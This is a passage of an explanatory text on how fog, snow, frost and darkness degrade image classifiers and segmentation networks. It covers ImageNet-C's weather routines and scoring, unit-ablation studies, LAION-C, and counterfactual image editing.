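The Cityscapes network, DeepLabv3+, does worst on people in fog, on sky at night and on terrain in snow. Other networks have the same weaknesses. Among five networks trained only on Cityscapes, none scored above 7% for sky at night or above 5% for terrain in snow, and all five did worse on people in fog than in any other condition.

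The researchers suggest that people and bicycles score low in fog because contrast is lost and distant figures are small, and that buildings, vegetation, traffic signs and sky are harder to label at night because they are dark or poorly lit. When a separate copy of the classifier is trained on each condition, road and sidewalk score lowest in snow, where the two look alike.

Comparing the two forms of the network also helps to show whether a condition destroys evidence or the network had not learned to use it. Training on night photographs raises the score for sky from 6.6% to 84.2%, so the pixels still contained most of what was needed to find the sky. The score for terrain in snow recovers to 47.0%, close to the 50.8% that the rain-trained copy reaches in rain. The score for bicycles in fog hardly improves, which suggests that the fog has removed the evidence. But a few hundred training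 photographs may not contain many bicycles, and the four conditions were not recorded in the same places, so some of the differences between conditions may come from the streets.

These percentages are from 2021, and newer networks do much better. A survey, *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), credits large pretrained networks with significant progress on unfamiliar images in general. For adaptation from Cityscapes to ACDC, *ICM* (2026) reports a much stronger baseline built on one such network, DINOv3, and a gain of more than 1.9 points over earlier methods. However, *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still calls ACDC a challenging benchmark. The table is therefore better evidence of which classes suffer in which condition than of how accurate a current network would be.

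### Snow as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. If nearly all the snowy photographs in a training set show ski slopes, snowfields and mountains, raising the scores of these labels whenever there is snow will lower the loss. The classifier may then also raise them for a snowy street.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. With softmax, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. If a model weighs each cue separately and correctly for its training data, the presence of snow should add

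$$\ln\frac{P(\text{snow}\mid\text{ski slope})}{P(\text{snow}\mid\text{street})}$$

to the lead of "ski slope" over "street". Suppose that 95% of the training photographs of ski slopes show snow, but only 1% of those of streets, which is close to the overall share of snow in the European photographs that Chu and colleagues counted. Snow then adds $\ln 95 \approx 4.6$ points. In a northern city in winter, where perhaps 40% of street photographs show snow, the right amount would be $\ln(0.95/0.40) \approx 0.9$. In the invented example, "street" led "ski slope" by 2.5 points in daylight. Adding 0.9 points to "ski slope" leaves "street" ahead, but adding 4.6 makes "ski slope" win.

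This can happen even under covariate shift, where the probability of "street" given the whole picture stays the same, because the probability of "street" given only the snow has changed a lot. A model that also gave enough weight to the kerbs, shop fronts and parked cars would label the picture correctly. Test images from the same source as the training images would not expose the problem, because snow predicts ski slopes in them too.

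Whether snow is a shortcut depends on the label. Snow is part of what makes a place a snowfield, and it is sensible evidence for a ski slope. It is less clearly good evidence for "ski resort", since a resort with lifts and hotels is still a ski resort when the snow has melted. One snow detector inside a network can therefore supply good evidence for one label and misleading evidence for another.

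### Switching off the snow detector

Networks trained on Places365 do contain such detectors. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined the VGG network that the Places team had trained. The network's last convolutional layer has 512 units. Each unit applies one learned filter across the image and produces a 14 by 14 map of numbers, which are high where the image matches the filter's pattern.

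To identify the pattern, the researchers marked the places where a unit's output was in its top 1%. A separate segmentation network marked where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared in the same photographs, and the researchers named the unit after the concept with the highest overlap (IoU). They found units for 51 kinds of object, as well as for object parts, materials and colours. The training labels named only scenes, so the network had learned to detect these things because they helped it tell scenes apart. The names are approximate. An "airplane" unit had an IoU of only 9%, although it did well at picking out ImageNet photographs of aircraft.

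The researchers then switched units off by setting their output to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still distinguish one scene category from all the others. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of photographs in the category that the network accepts and the share of other photographs that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units by their effect on training images and reported results on validation images.

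For "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left working | Balanced accuracy, "ski resort" | Top-1 accuracy, all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| all but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

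If the network almost never labels other places "ski resort", the fall in balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% means that it goes from recognising about 63% of ski resorts to about 28%. With 20 units turned off it would recognise only 7%, while its accuracy over all categories drops by less than a percentage point. Removing the 20 most important units for each of the other categories has a similar effect, lowering that category's balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average.

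The researchers intervened in the network, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation between snow and the label. The snow unit contributes to recognising ski resorts, and this network would probably be worse at recognising a ski resort photographed without snow. But the 64.0% figure is for four units together, so it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to snow.

The experiment also gives only limited evidence about snowy photographs of other places. Removing snow evidence from a photograph of a ski resort can make the network miss the resort, but adding snow evidence to a photograph of a street might or might not make "ski resort" the top label, because the units that detect cars and roads still support "street". A snowy residential street would probably activate the units for houses and trees as well as the one for snow, which makes the mistake plausible, but Bau and colleagues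 did not test this. A direct test would force the snow unit on for photographs of streets, or edit the photographs, for instance by turning grass into snow, and count how many labels changed.

In one attack they examined, adversarial noise made the network label a ski resort "bedroom". The noise lowered the response of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised the response of units for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original label and the false one. The example shows how a wrong label can arise inside the network, but it does not show that weather has the same effect.

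### Winter labels on ordinary landscapes

The closest evidence on snow in ordinary scenes comes from ecology. In *Integrating camera imagery, crowdsourcing, and deep learning to improve high-frequency automated monitoring*, Kosmala, Hufkens and Richardson (2018) wanted to detect snow in pictures from 133 fixed cameras, mostly in North America, overlooking forests, grassland, tundra, farms and towns. Three people judged each midday picture, leaving 172,927 usable images, 22.4% of them with snow.

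The researchers ran the unmodified Places365 version of VGG on these images. They counted an image as snowy if the network's top five labels included iceberg, outdoor ice skating rink, snowy mountain, ski resort, ski slope or snowfield. This rule matched the human judgement for 83.2% of the images, a modest result, since always answering "no snow" would have been right for 77.6%.

The two figures imply that at least a quarter of the snowy landscapes had a label such as "snowfield" or "ski slope" among the first five. The rule can beat "no snow every time" only by identifying snowy images, and each false alarm lowers its accuracy. So the snowy images it identified must make up at least 83.2 − 77.6 = 5.6% of all images, which is a quarter of the snowy ones. This is what one would expect if the network used snow as a cue for these labels. These cases aren't necessarily errors, because the winter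 label may have ranked only fifth, and "snowfield" is a fair description of some snow-covered meadows.

Kosmala and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values, with only two labels, snow and no snow. It was 91.6% accurate on cameras it had not seen in training. It detected 83.3% of the snowy images, and the ones it missed mostly showed thin or patchy snow. The missed images were often hard for people too, and the human judges had disagreed on 43% of them, compared with 6% of all images.

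The false alarms reveal more about what misleads the classifiers. They sometimes reported snow when there was ice on a lake, glare from wet pavement, water on the lens, or fog and mist. At unfamiliar sites, white vehicles and buildings could have the same effect. The added classifier made these errors, but it used values computed by the Places365 network, and those values can evidently be similar for fog and snow. The pale haze of fog may therefore raise a scene classifier's scores for winter labels as well as hide the background.

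## Simulated snow and fog in corruption benchmarks

To measure how often fog changes a classifier's label, researchers need the same photograph with and without fog. Such pairs are hard to collect outdoors, so Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote image-processing routines that add weather and other damage to any photograph. In 2019 they used these routines to make ImageNet-C, applying 15 corruptions at five severities each to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. This gives 75 damaged copies of each image, or 3.75 million test images. Each copy keeps the object label of its original.

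The corruptions form four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar ones. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on the lens.

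### The four weather routines

The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, and each weather routine in it is only a few lines long. The descriptions below use pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The brightness corruption is the simplest. It separates each pixel's brightness from its colour, adds a fixed amount to the brightness and caps the result at 1, the maximum. At severity 5 it adds 0.5, so every pixel with a brightness of 0.5 or more reaches the maximum, and a light grey wall becomes the same white as a cloud behind it.

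**Fog** starts with a random cloud pattern. The software assigns values to a few widely spaced points, fills in the points between them with averages plus a random amount, and repeats this at ever smaller distances. The result, $F$, is a blotchy grey texture with values from 0 to 1, different for every image. The routine adds $c$ times this texture to the photograph $J$ and then scales the sum back down. If the brightest pixel in the photograph is 1, this works out as

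$$I = \frac{J + cF}{1+c} = J\,t + F\,(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

ImageNet-C's fog formula has the same form as the optical model of fog. In real fog, the transmission $t$ falls with distance and the atmospheric light is roughly the same everywhere. ImageNet-C instead uses the same $t$ for every pixel, and its "atmospheric light" is a cloud pattern that varies from black to white across the frame. At severity 5, $t$ is 0.25, so the whole scene loses as much contrast as objects 46 metres away in fog with a visibility of 100 metres. Where the cloud pattern is close to 0, the routine darkens the picture to a quarter of its original brightness, whereas daytime fog would make a dark surface paler.

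**Frost** imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. The routine picks one of five pictures of frost, cuts out a random piece, multiplies the piece and the photograph by separate weights, and adds them together. The weights add up to more than 1, so pale crystals over a pale background turn pure white.

**Snow** takes the most steps. The software draws a random number for each pixel, enlarges the speckle so that single dots become flakes, and deletes all values below a threshold. It smears the flakes into streaks at a random angle. It then whitens the photograph by mixing it with a paler, greyer copy, and adds the streaks twice, the second time upside down. At severity 5 the whitening turns a grey pixel of brightness $J$ into $1.225J + 0.225$. Grey pixels brighter than 0.63 therefore turn white even where there is no flake, while dark surfaces stay fairly distinct.

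| Severity | Brightness: amount added | Fog: contrast left | Frost: weight of photograph / frost | Snow: weight of original when whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 40% | 1.00 / 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 29% | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 29% | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.55 |

The researchers chose the severity scale, and its steps do not correspond to physical units such as metres of visibility or centimetres of snow. Fog at severities 3 and 4 removes the same amount of contrast and differs only in how blotchy the pattern is.

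### What the routines leave out

ImageNet-C has no corruption that simulates night, and none that adds street lamps, halos or black skies. Its brightness routine only makes pictures brighter, and its contrast routine pulls all pixels towards the average colour without darkening the scene. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons but leaves the picture as bright as day. The noise is also stronger than the 4% of the signal estimated earlier for a grey wall at night. A white pixel receives 60 photons on average at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5, so the noise is 13% and 58% of the signal.

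The snow routine leaves the ground bare, so a "mountain" does not become a "mountain snowy" and the original label stays correct. This also means the routine cannot test whether a classifier mistakes a white street for a "ski slope". It mainly tests how well a model classifies images with hidden and washed-out detail.

Fog that ignores distance is the easiest of these problems to fix if the distances are known. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 corruptions, most of which use scene depth. Its fog routine applies the optical model to each pixel, so the background disappears first. For datasets without recorded depth, such as ImageNet, the paper uses MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph.

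To make the severities comparable, they adjusted each corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C until both versions changed the images equally on average, according to a standard measure of image similarity. The two versions still degrade different parts of the image. With the fog used in the earlier example, a wall 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one at 100 metres keeps 5%, whereas ImageNet-C at severity 5 leaves both with 25%. This difference probably matters more for scenes than for objects, because realistic fog may leave a dog in the foreground clear but will obscure the skyline that identifies a city view.

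The fog is still approximate. MiDaS estimates relative depth, so the visibility in metres is unknown, and an error in the depth map puts fog in the wrong place. Kar and colleagues include no snow, but they do include a low-light corruption, which darkens the picture and adds photon and electronic noise. It doesn't require depth and resembles night more than anything in ImageNet-C does, but it adds no lamps. Their routines for moving light sources and shadows require a full three-dimensional model of the scene, which ordinary photographs don't have.

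The first version of 3D Common Corruptions contains about a million corrupted images made from 16,000 photographs in Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, and was used mainly to test networks that estimate depth and surface orientation. A later version applies the corruptions to the ImageNet validation set. *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* (Kar, 2022) reports that this version exposed weaknesses in recent ImageNet models that the original 2D corruptions had missed.

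### Two ways to score a model

A model's error rate in fog depends on how thick the fog is and on how accurate the model is on clean images. ImageNet-C has one score that adjusts for the difficulty of the corruption and another that also adjusts for the model's error on clean images.

Let $E_{s,c}$ be a model's top-1 error, the share of wrong first choices, on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) compares it with the error of a reference model:

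$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

Each score is a classifier's error on one corruption divided by the error of AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet. Researchers usually multiply the scores by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption and lower scores are better. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average score over all 15 corruptions.

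The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The two scores can rank models differently. Here is an invented example with a single severity of fog:

| Model | Error, clean | Error, fog | CE | Rise in error | Relative CE |
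|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.43 | 0.83 | 100 | 0.40 | 100 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.20 | 50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 54 | 0.25 | 62.5 |

Model B makes fewer errors than model A in fog, so it is the better choice for labeling foggy pictures. But B is more sensitive to fog, which adds 25 percentage points to its error rate and only 20 to A's, and it does better in fog only because its error rate was already lower in clear air.

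Both scores have side effects. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to mild corruptions, so one percentage point of error on brightness changes the score about one and a half times as much as one point on snow. The relative score is unstable for corruptions that raised AlexNet's error only slightly. JPEG compression raised it by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet, a small network of the time, had a relative score of 229 for that corruption. A different problem arises for corruptions that raised AlexNet's error a lot. AlexNet got 86.7% of the snowy images wrong, so its error had little room to rise further, while a network with a lower clean error has more room.

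### Weather scores in 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 was the most accurate in their main comparison, with an error of 23.9% on clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The error rates for ResNet-50 in this table were derived from its published scores.

| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
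|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 86.7% | about 68% | 78 | 101 |
| frost | 82.7% | about 62% | 75 | 97 |
| fog | 81.9% | about 54% | 66 | 79 |
| brightness | 56.5% | about 32% | 57 | 62 |
| all 15 corruptions | – | – | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet in every kind of weather, but snow raised its error by 44 percentage points over clean images, about as much as it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" between the two networks. This holds for snow and frost, although AlexNet's error had little room to rise further. The scores for fog and brightness show improved robustness, but the average over 15 corruptions hides it.

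They also made short sequences in which a corruption grows a little from one frame to the next, and counted how often the label changed between neighbouring frames. With snow, AlexNet changed its label 11.9% of the time and ResNet-50 about 7.5%. With brightness, the rates were 4.9% and about 3%. A person would rarely notice the difference between two neighbouring frames, so in many frames the top two labels must have had nearly equal scores.

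These results are out of date. In 2019, a larger network, ResNeXt-101, already had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. The table is now useful mainly as the baseline for later claims of improvement.

### People and networks on degraded scenes

All of these scores are for objects. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of their paper, suggested applying the same routines to Places365 photographs but gave no results. This modest experiment would apply four weather routines at five severities to the 18,250 validation images, producing 365,000 test images. Each result could be compared with the label for the original photograph.

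A related experiment used scene photographs but other kinds of damage. In *Assessing Neural Network Scene Classification from Degraded Images*, Tadros, Cullen and colleagues (2019) took 200 photographs from Places-205, the predecessor of Places365. Half showed indoor places such as kitchens and offices, and half showed outdoor ones such as coasts, highways and snowfields. The researchers made 34 altered versions of each photograph by blurring it, adding noise, shuffling square blocks, drawing a grid of thin lines over it or changing its colours, which gave 7,000 images including the originals.

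The task was to say whether the place was indoors or outdoors. The researchers analysed answers from 207 people recruited online, who saw each scene only once, in a randomly chosen version, and had as much time as they wanted. PlacesNet, an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene categories, answered "outdoors" if at least three of its top five labels were outdoor places. InOutNet was a similar network trained directly to classify scenes as indoors or outdoors. For comparison, the simplest classifier used only the average hue, saturation and brightness of each image.

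| Observer | Original images | All 7,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| people | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| PlacesNet | 98.5% | 74.1% |
| InOutNet | 98.0% | 76.3% |
| three colour averages | 69.0% | 67.6% |

People and networks were almost equally accurate on intact photographs, but the damage lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the networks' by 22 to 24. Since guessing would give 50%, PlacesNet lost half of its advantage over chance. The thin grid had almost no effect on people, even when it covered every other pixel, but the networks began to fail when the line spacing approached 11 pixels, the width of their first-layer filters. This suggests that a regular pattern that people ignore can disrupt the edges and textures the first layer responds to. Falling snow is also a pattern laid over the scene, though a much less regular one.

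At the heaviest blur, classifying scenes by their three colour averages was more accurate than the networks or the people. Blur does not change a scene's average colour, but the networks evidently made poor use of that information.

Tadros and colleagues show that a scene classifier can match people on clean photographs and still lose about twice as much accuracy as people do when the images are damaged. Their study can't show how weather affects scene labels, because none of the alterations imitates weather. PlacesNet was also already an old design in 2019. The task is too coarse to count the most typical winter errors, since a classifier that mistakes a snowy street for a ski slope still gives the correct answer, "outdoors".

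### Overlapping corruptions distort the average

The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, although three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. If a network that is robust to one kind of noise is also robust to the other two, the average counts the same ability three times.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far this happens. They define a network's robustness $R_c$ as its accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean images. To compare two corruptions, they train three copies of a network: one on clean images, one with corruption 1 added to half of its training images, and one with corruption 2 added in the same way. The overlap score is

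$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)} - R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{(2)} - R_2^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_1^{(2)} - R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{(1)} - R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

where the number in brackets shows which corruption the network trained on, and "std" is the copy trained on clean images. Suppose that training on blur raises robustness to blur from 0.50 to 0.90, and training on noise raises it to 0.70. Noise training then brings half of the possible gain. If blur training brings 30% of the possible gain against noise, the overlap score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that the two corruptions are interchangeable, and 0 that practice on either is no help with the other.

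They computed the score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using 100 ImageNet classes and two network designs. The two designs gave very similar results. The kinds of noise overlapped heavily with each other, and the corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) generally did too.

To see how this affects the average, Laugros and colleagues put the noises, the blurs and pixelation into one set of eight corruptions. The other seven are the four weather corruptions plus contrast, elastic stretching and JPEG compression. The researchers then looked up the scores of four versions of ResNet-50 trained on altered images to make them more robust.

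| ResNet-50 version | Mean CE, noise, blur and pixelation | Mean CE, weather and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 81 | 73 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

Every version improved more on the first set. The clearest case is ANT, which gained 21 points on noise, blur and pixelation but only 5 on the set that includes weather. Its mCE improves by about 13.5 points, which greatly overstates how much it helps in snow. Training on a much larger collection of labelled photographs also helps unevenly. In the supplement to Hendrycks (2021), *The Many Faces*, it lowers ResNet-50's error score from 80 to 61 on Gaussian noise, but only from 78 to 69 on snow, 66 to 61 on fog and 75 to 71 on frost.

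Laugros and colleagues also found types of damage that the benchmark does not cover, such as a plain square over part of the image, which had zero overlap with all 15 corruptions. Three of the four "robust" networks did worse on it than the standard ResNet-50, and AugMix did no better. Real snow also covers parts of a scene completely, so a good mCE may be a poor guide to how well a network handles that kind of obstruction. Reporting results for snow, frost, fog and brightness separately, as the original paper did, would avoid the distorted average.

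### LAION-C and models trained on the web

ImageNet-C was meant to test models on kinds of image corruption that were not in their training data. But Li and colleagues found the same kinds in web images, so a model trained on web images, like CLIP, may score well because its training data included similar corruptions.

If a model has seen fog before, its score on foggy images is no evidence that it would classify images correctly in a condition it has not seen. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a camera to work in fog, but Li and colleagues wanted to measure performance in unseen conditions. In 2025 they built LAION-C, named after the LAION collections of captioned web images, from six distortions so artificial that they should be very rare online.

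| Distortion | What it does to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour |
| Glitched | shifts blocks sideways and misaligns the colour channels |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and so on |
| Stickers | covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs |
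| Luminance checkerboard | makes the cells of a 14 by 14 grid alternately lighter and darker |

The researchers set five levels for each distortion so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect at the first to chance at the last, either for people or for a mid-sized vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and compares them. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, because people cannot choose quickly among hundreds of names. Guessing among the 16 would give 6.25% accuracy. The 273 hand-checked photographs per class yield about 131,000 distorted images.

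Apart from the search for examples, they had two kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One was difficulty. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, the scores of the better models levelled off, while their scores on LAION-C were still widely spread. This is indirect, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The other was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which converts the images in two collections into lists of numbers and compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ of those lists:

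$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

They used a CLIP network for the conversion and found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. LAION-C was farther away, as they expected. But some of the 40 must come from ImageNet's choice of subjects rather than the damage, and separating the two would require the distance between LAION and undamaged ImageNet photographs. The distance also compares whole collections, so it can't measure how familiar fog in particular is.

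For the human baseline, 19 students each completed 600 image-classification trials in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the full set. They also gave a sample of 48,000 images to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers.

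| Observer | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
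| best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

The best models beat the best people overall, mostly because of their lead on the checkerboard, shape and sticker distortions. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model are within about five percentage points of each other. Older networks do much worse. The ResNet-50 in this test correctly classifies 81% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when choosing among 1,000 classes, but only 20% of the distorted images when choosing among 16 classes.

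The distorted images still contain enough information for a correct answer. Training one large CLIP-based model on 336,000 images with the same distortions raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines. The researchers did this only to check that the test was solvable, and they advise against training on LAION-C otherwise.

Models with high accuracy did not necessarily work as people do. The researchers compared the mistakes of people and models with a statistic that is 1 if both fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes overlap only by chance, and the values stayed below about 0.45. Stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object on average, and the researchers think that some models got those images right by using the background. That is a shortcut when the label names an object, but the background is legitimate evidence for a scene classifier,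 so using it could be a strength.

Some web-trained models do well on LAION-C, even though its distortions were almost certainly absent from their training data. This weakens the suspicion that such models only do well on kinds of damage they were trained on. But LAION-C provides no evidence that they can handle weather, because none of its six distortions is snow, fog, frost or darkness. The closest is the checkerboard, which varies the lighting across the image but leaves every object fully visible and in sharp focus.

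### Fog and frost on CLIP and DINOv2 in 2026

More recently, in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on 142 million images without captions or labels. Both models convert an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other software can use to label the image or estimate depth. The researchers applied nine of the ImageNet-C corruptions, including fog, frost and brightness but not snow, at five evenly spaced strengths.

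They first measured how far the embedding moves when the image changes. Each embedding is a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the altered versions of one photograph form a small cloud of points. The researchers take the radius $r$ of the smallest ball that contains them all:

$$r = \min_{z}\ \max_{k}\ \lVert f(P(x,k)) - z \rVert_2$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is photograph $x$ with the corruption at strength $k$, $f$ gives the embedding, and $z$ is the centre of the ball. A radius of 0 means the corruption has no effect, and 1 is the worst possible value. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius increased. Computing the radius requires no labels, so someone could use it to find which unlabelled scene photographs are most likely to be misclassified in simulated fog.

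The researchers then measured accuracy for the strongest version of each model. CLIP chose among class names written as text, without further training. For DINOv2, they used a single-layer classifier trained on its embeddings. Food101 is a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

| Condition | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
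| fog | 66.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |

Fog lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.4 points and DINOv2's by half a point, whereas it had lowered ResNet-50's by about 30 points in 2019. Part of the difference is due to weaker fog, since Liu and colleagues used densities $c$ from 0.5 to 2.5, and ImageNet-C uses 1.5 to 3. Their three strongest settings match the densities of ImageNet-C's severities 1 to 3. Even if the two weakest had no effect, the average loss over the other three would be about 4 points for CLIP and 0.8 for DINOv2. So most of the improvement is probably real, although we can't tell from the experiment whether it comes from better networks or from foggy pictures in the training data.

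Frost remained more damaging, with losses of 3 to 13 points, although the strongest frost tested was also milder than the ImageNet-C maximum. In a separate test on indoor photographs, frost raised DINOv2's depth-estimation error from 0.35 to 0.47, the largest increase of the nine corruptions. Frost probably does more damage than this kind of fog because it covers parts of the picture with crystals, while the fog lowers contrast by the same factor everywhere, which a network can largely undo by rescaling its internal values. Rescaling would help much less with a distant skyline in real fog, where almost no contrast is left.

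## Editing a photograph to change one condition

Comparing the snowy photographs in a test set with the rest is a poor way to measure the effect of snow. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used a segmentation network to find 246 images containing snow among the 50,000 ImageNet test images. A VGG network labelled 92% of these correctly, compared with 74% of all the images. Snow is unlikely to make objects easier to recognise. The 246 images probably show mostly skis, dog sleds and other things that people photograph in snow, and snow is a useful cue for those labels. To measure how snow affects the classification of a street scene, researchers have to change only the snow in the photograph.

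### One photograph, two predictions

A counterfactual test changes one specified property of a photograph and compares the classifier's labels for the two versions. ImageNet-C does this crudely because its routines ignore what the picture shows. An editing method that accounts for the picture's content can put snow on the road and leave the shop windows clear, so it can add the wintry cues that might lead the classifier to label a street as a ski slope.

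Suppose, with invented figures, that a Places365 classifier labels 400 photographs of streets, once as they are and once with snow added:

| | Snowy version correct | Snowy version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 160 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 160 |

Accuracy is 220/400 = 55% on the originals and 180/400 = 45% on the snowy versions. The 320 photographs with the same outcome in both versions cancel out, so the drop is

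$$\frac{60-20}{400} = 10\ \text{percentage points}$$

Using the same streets twice also makes the measured drop more precise. Its margin of error is about 4 points, compared with about 7 if the test used two separate sets of 400 streets, one clear and one snowy.

Some researchers count only the photographs that the classifier labelled correctly before the edit. By that count, adding snow makes the classifier mislabel 60 of 220 photographs, or 27%. The 10-point figure is the change in accuracy that a user would notice. The difference between the two figures is large for Places365 classifiers because they get nearly half of the unedited photographs wrong.

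A changed label is evidence against the classifier only if the edit added little besides snow and the original label, "street", is still correct. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, a 2025 overview, also recommends edits that look like photographs, because a classifier might otherwise react to the picture's artificial look.

### Repainting grass, roads and beds

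Santurkar and colleagues built an automatic pipeline for such edits, mainly to test a way of rewriting a network's weights so that the network treats snow like road. They used the pipeline on classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places365.

The pipeline first searches every test image for a concept, such as grass. The researchers used two existing segmentation networks, one that recognises 182 concepts and another that recognises 1,230. They counted a pixel as grass only if the network's confidence was above a threshold, and required at least 100 such pixels in an image, about 0.2% of an ImageNet picture at the size they used.

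The next step is to repaint that area using style transfer, which keeps the outlines of one picture and applies the colours and textures of another. The researchers chose 14 styles, including snow, sand, gravel, wood, graffiti and autumn colours, with three sample pictures of each. In the snow style, a lawn becomes white and grainy, while the dog on it and the sky above are meant to stay the same.

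They then measured the drop in accuracy. For class $c$, concept $k$ and style $s$, this is

$$\Delta_{c,k,s} = \text{acc}(\text{originals}) - \text{acc}(\text{versions with } k \text{ in style } s)$$

calculated only on images of class $c$ that contain the concept.

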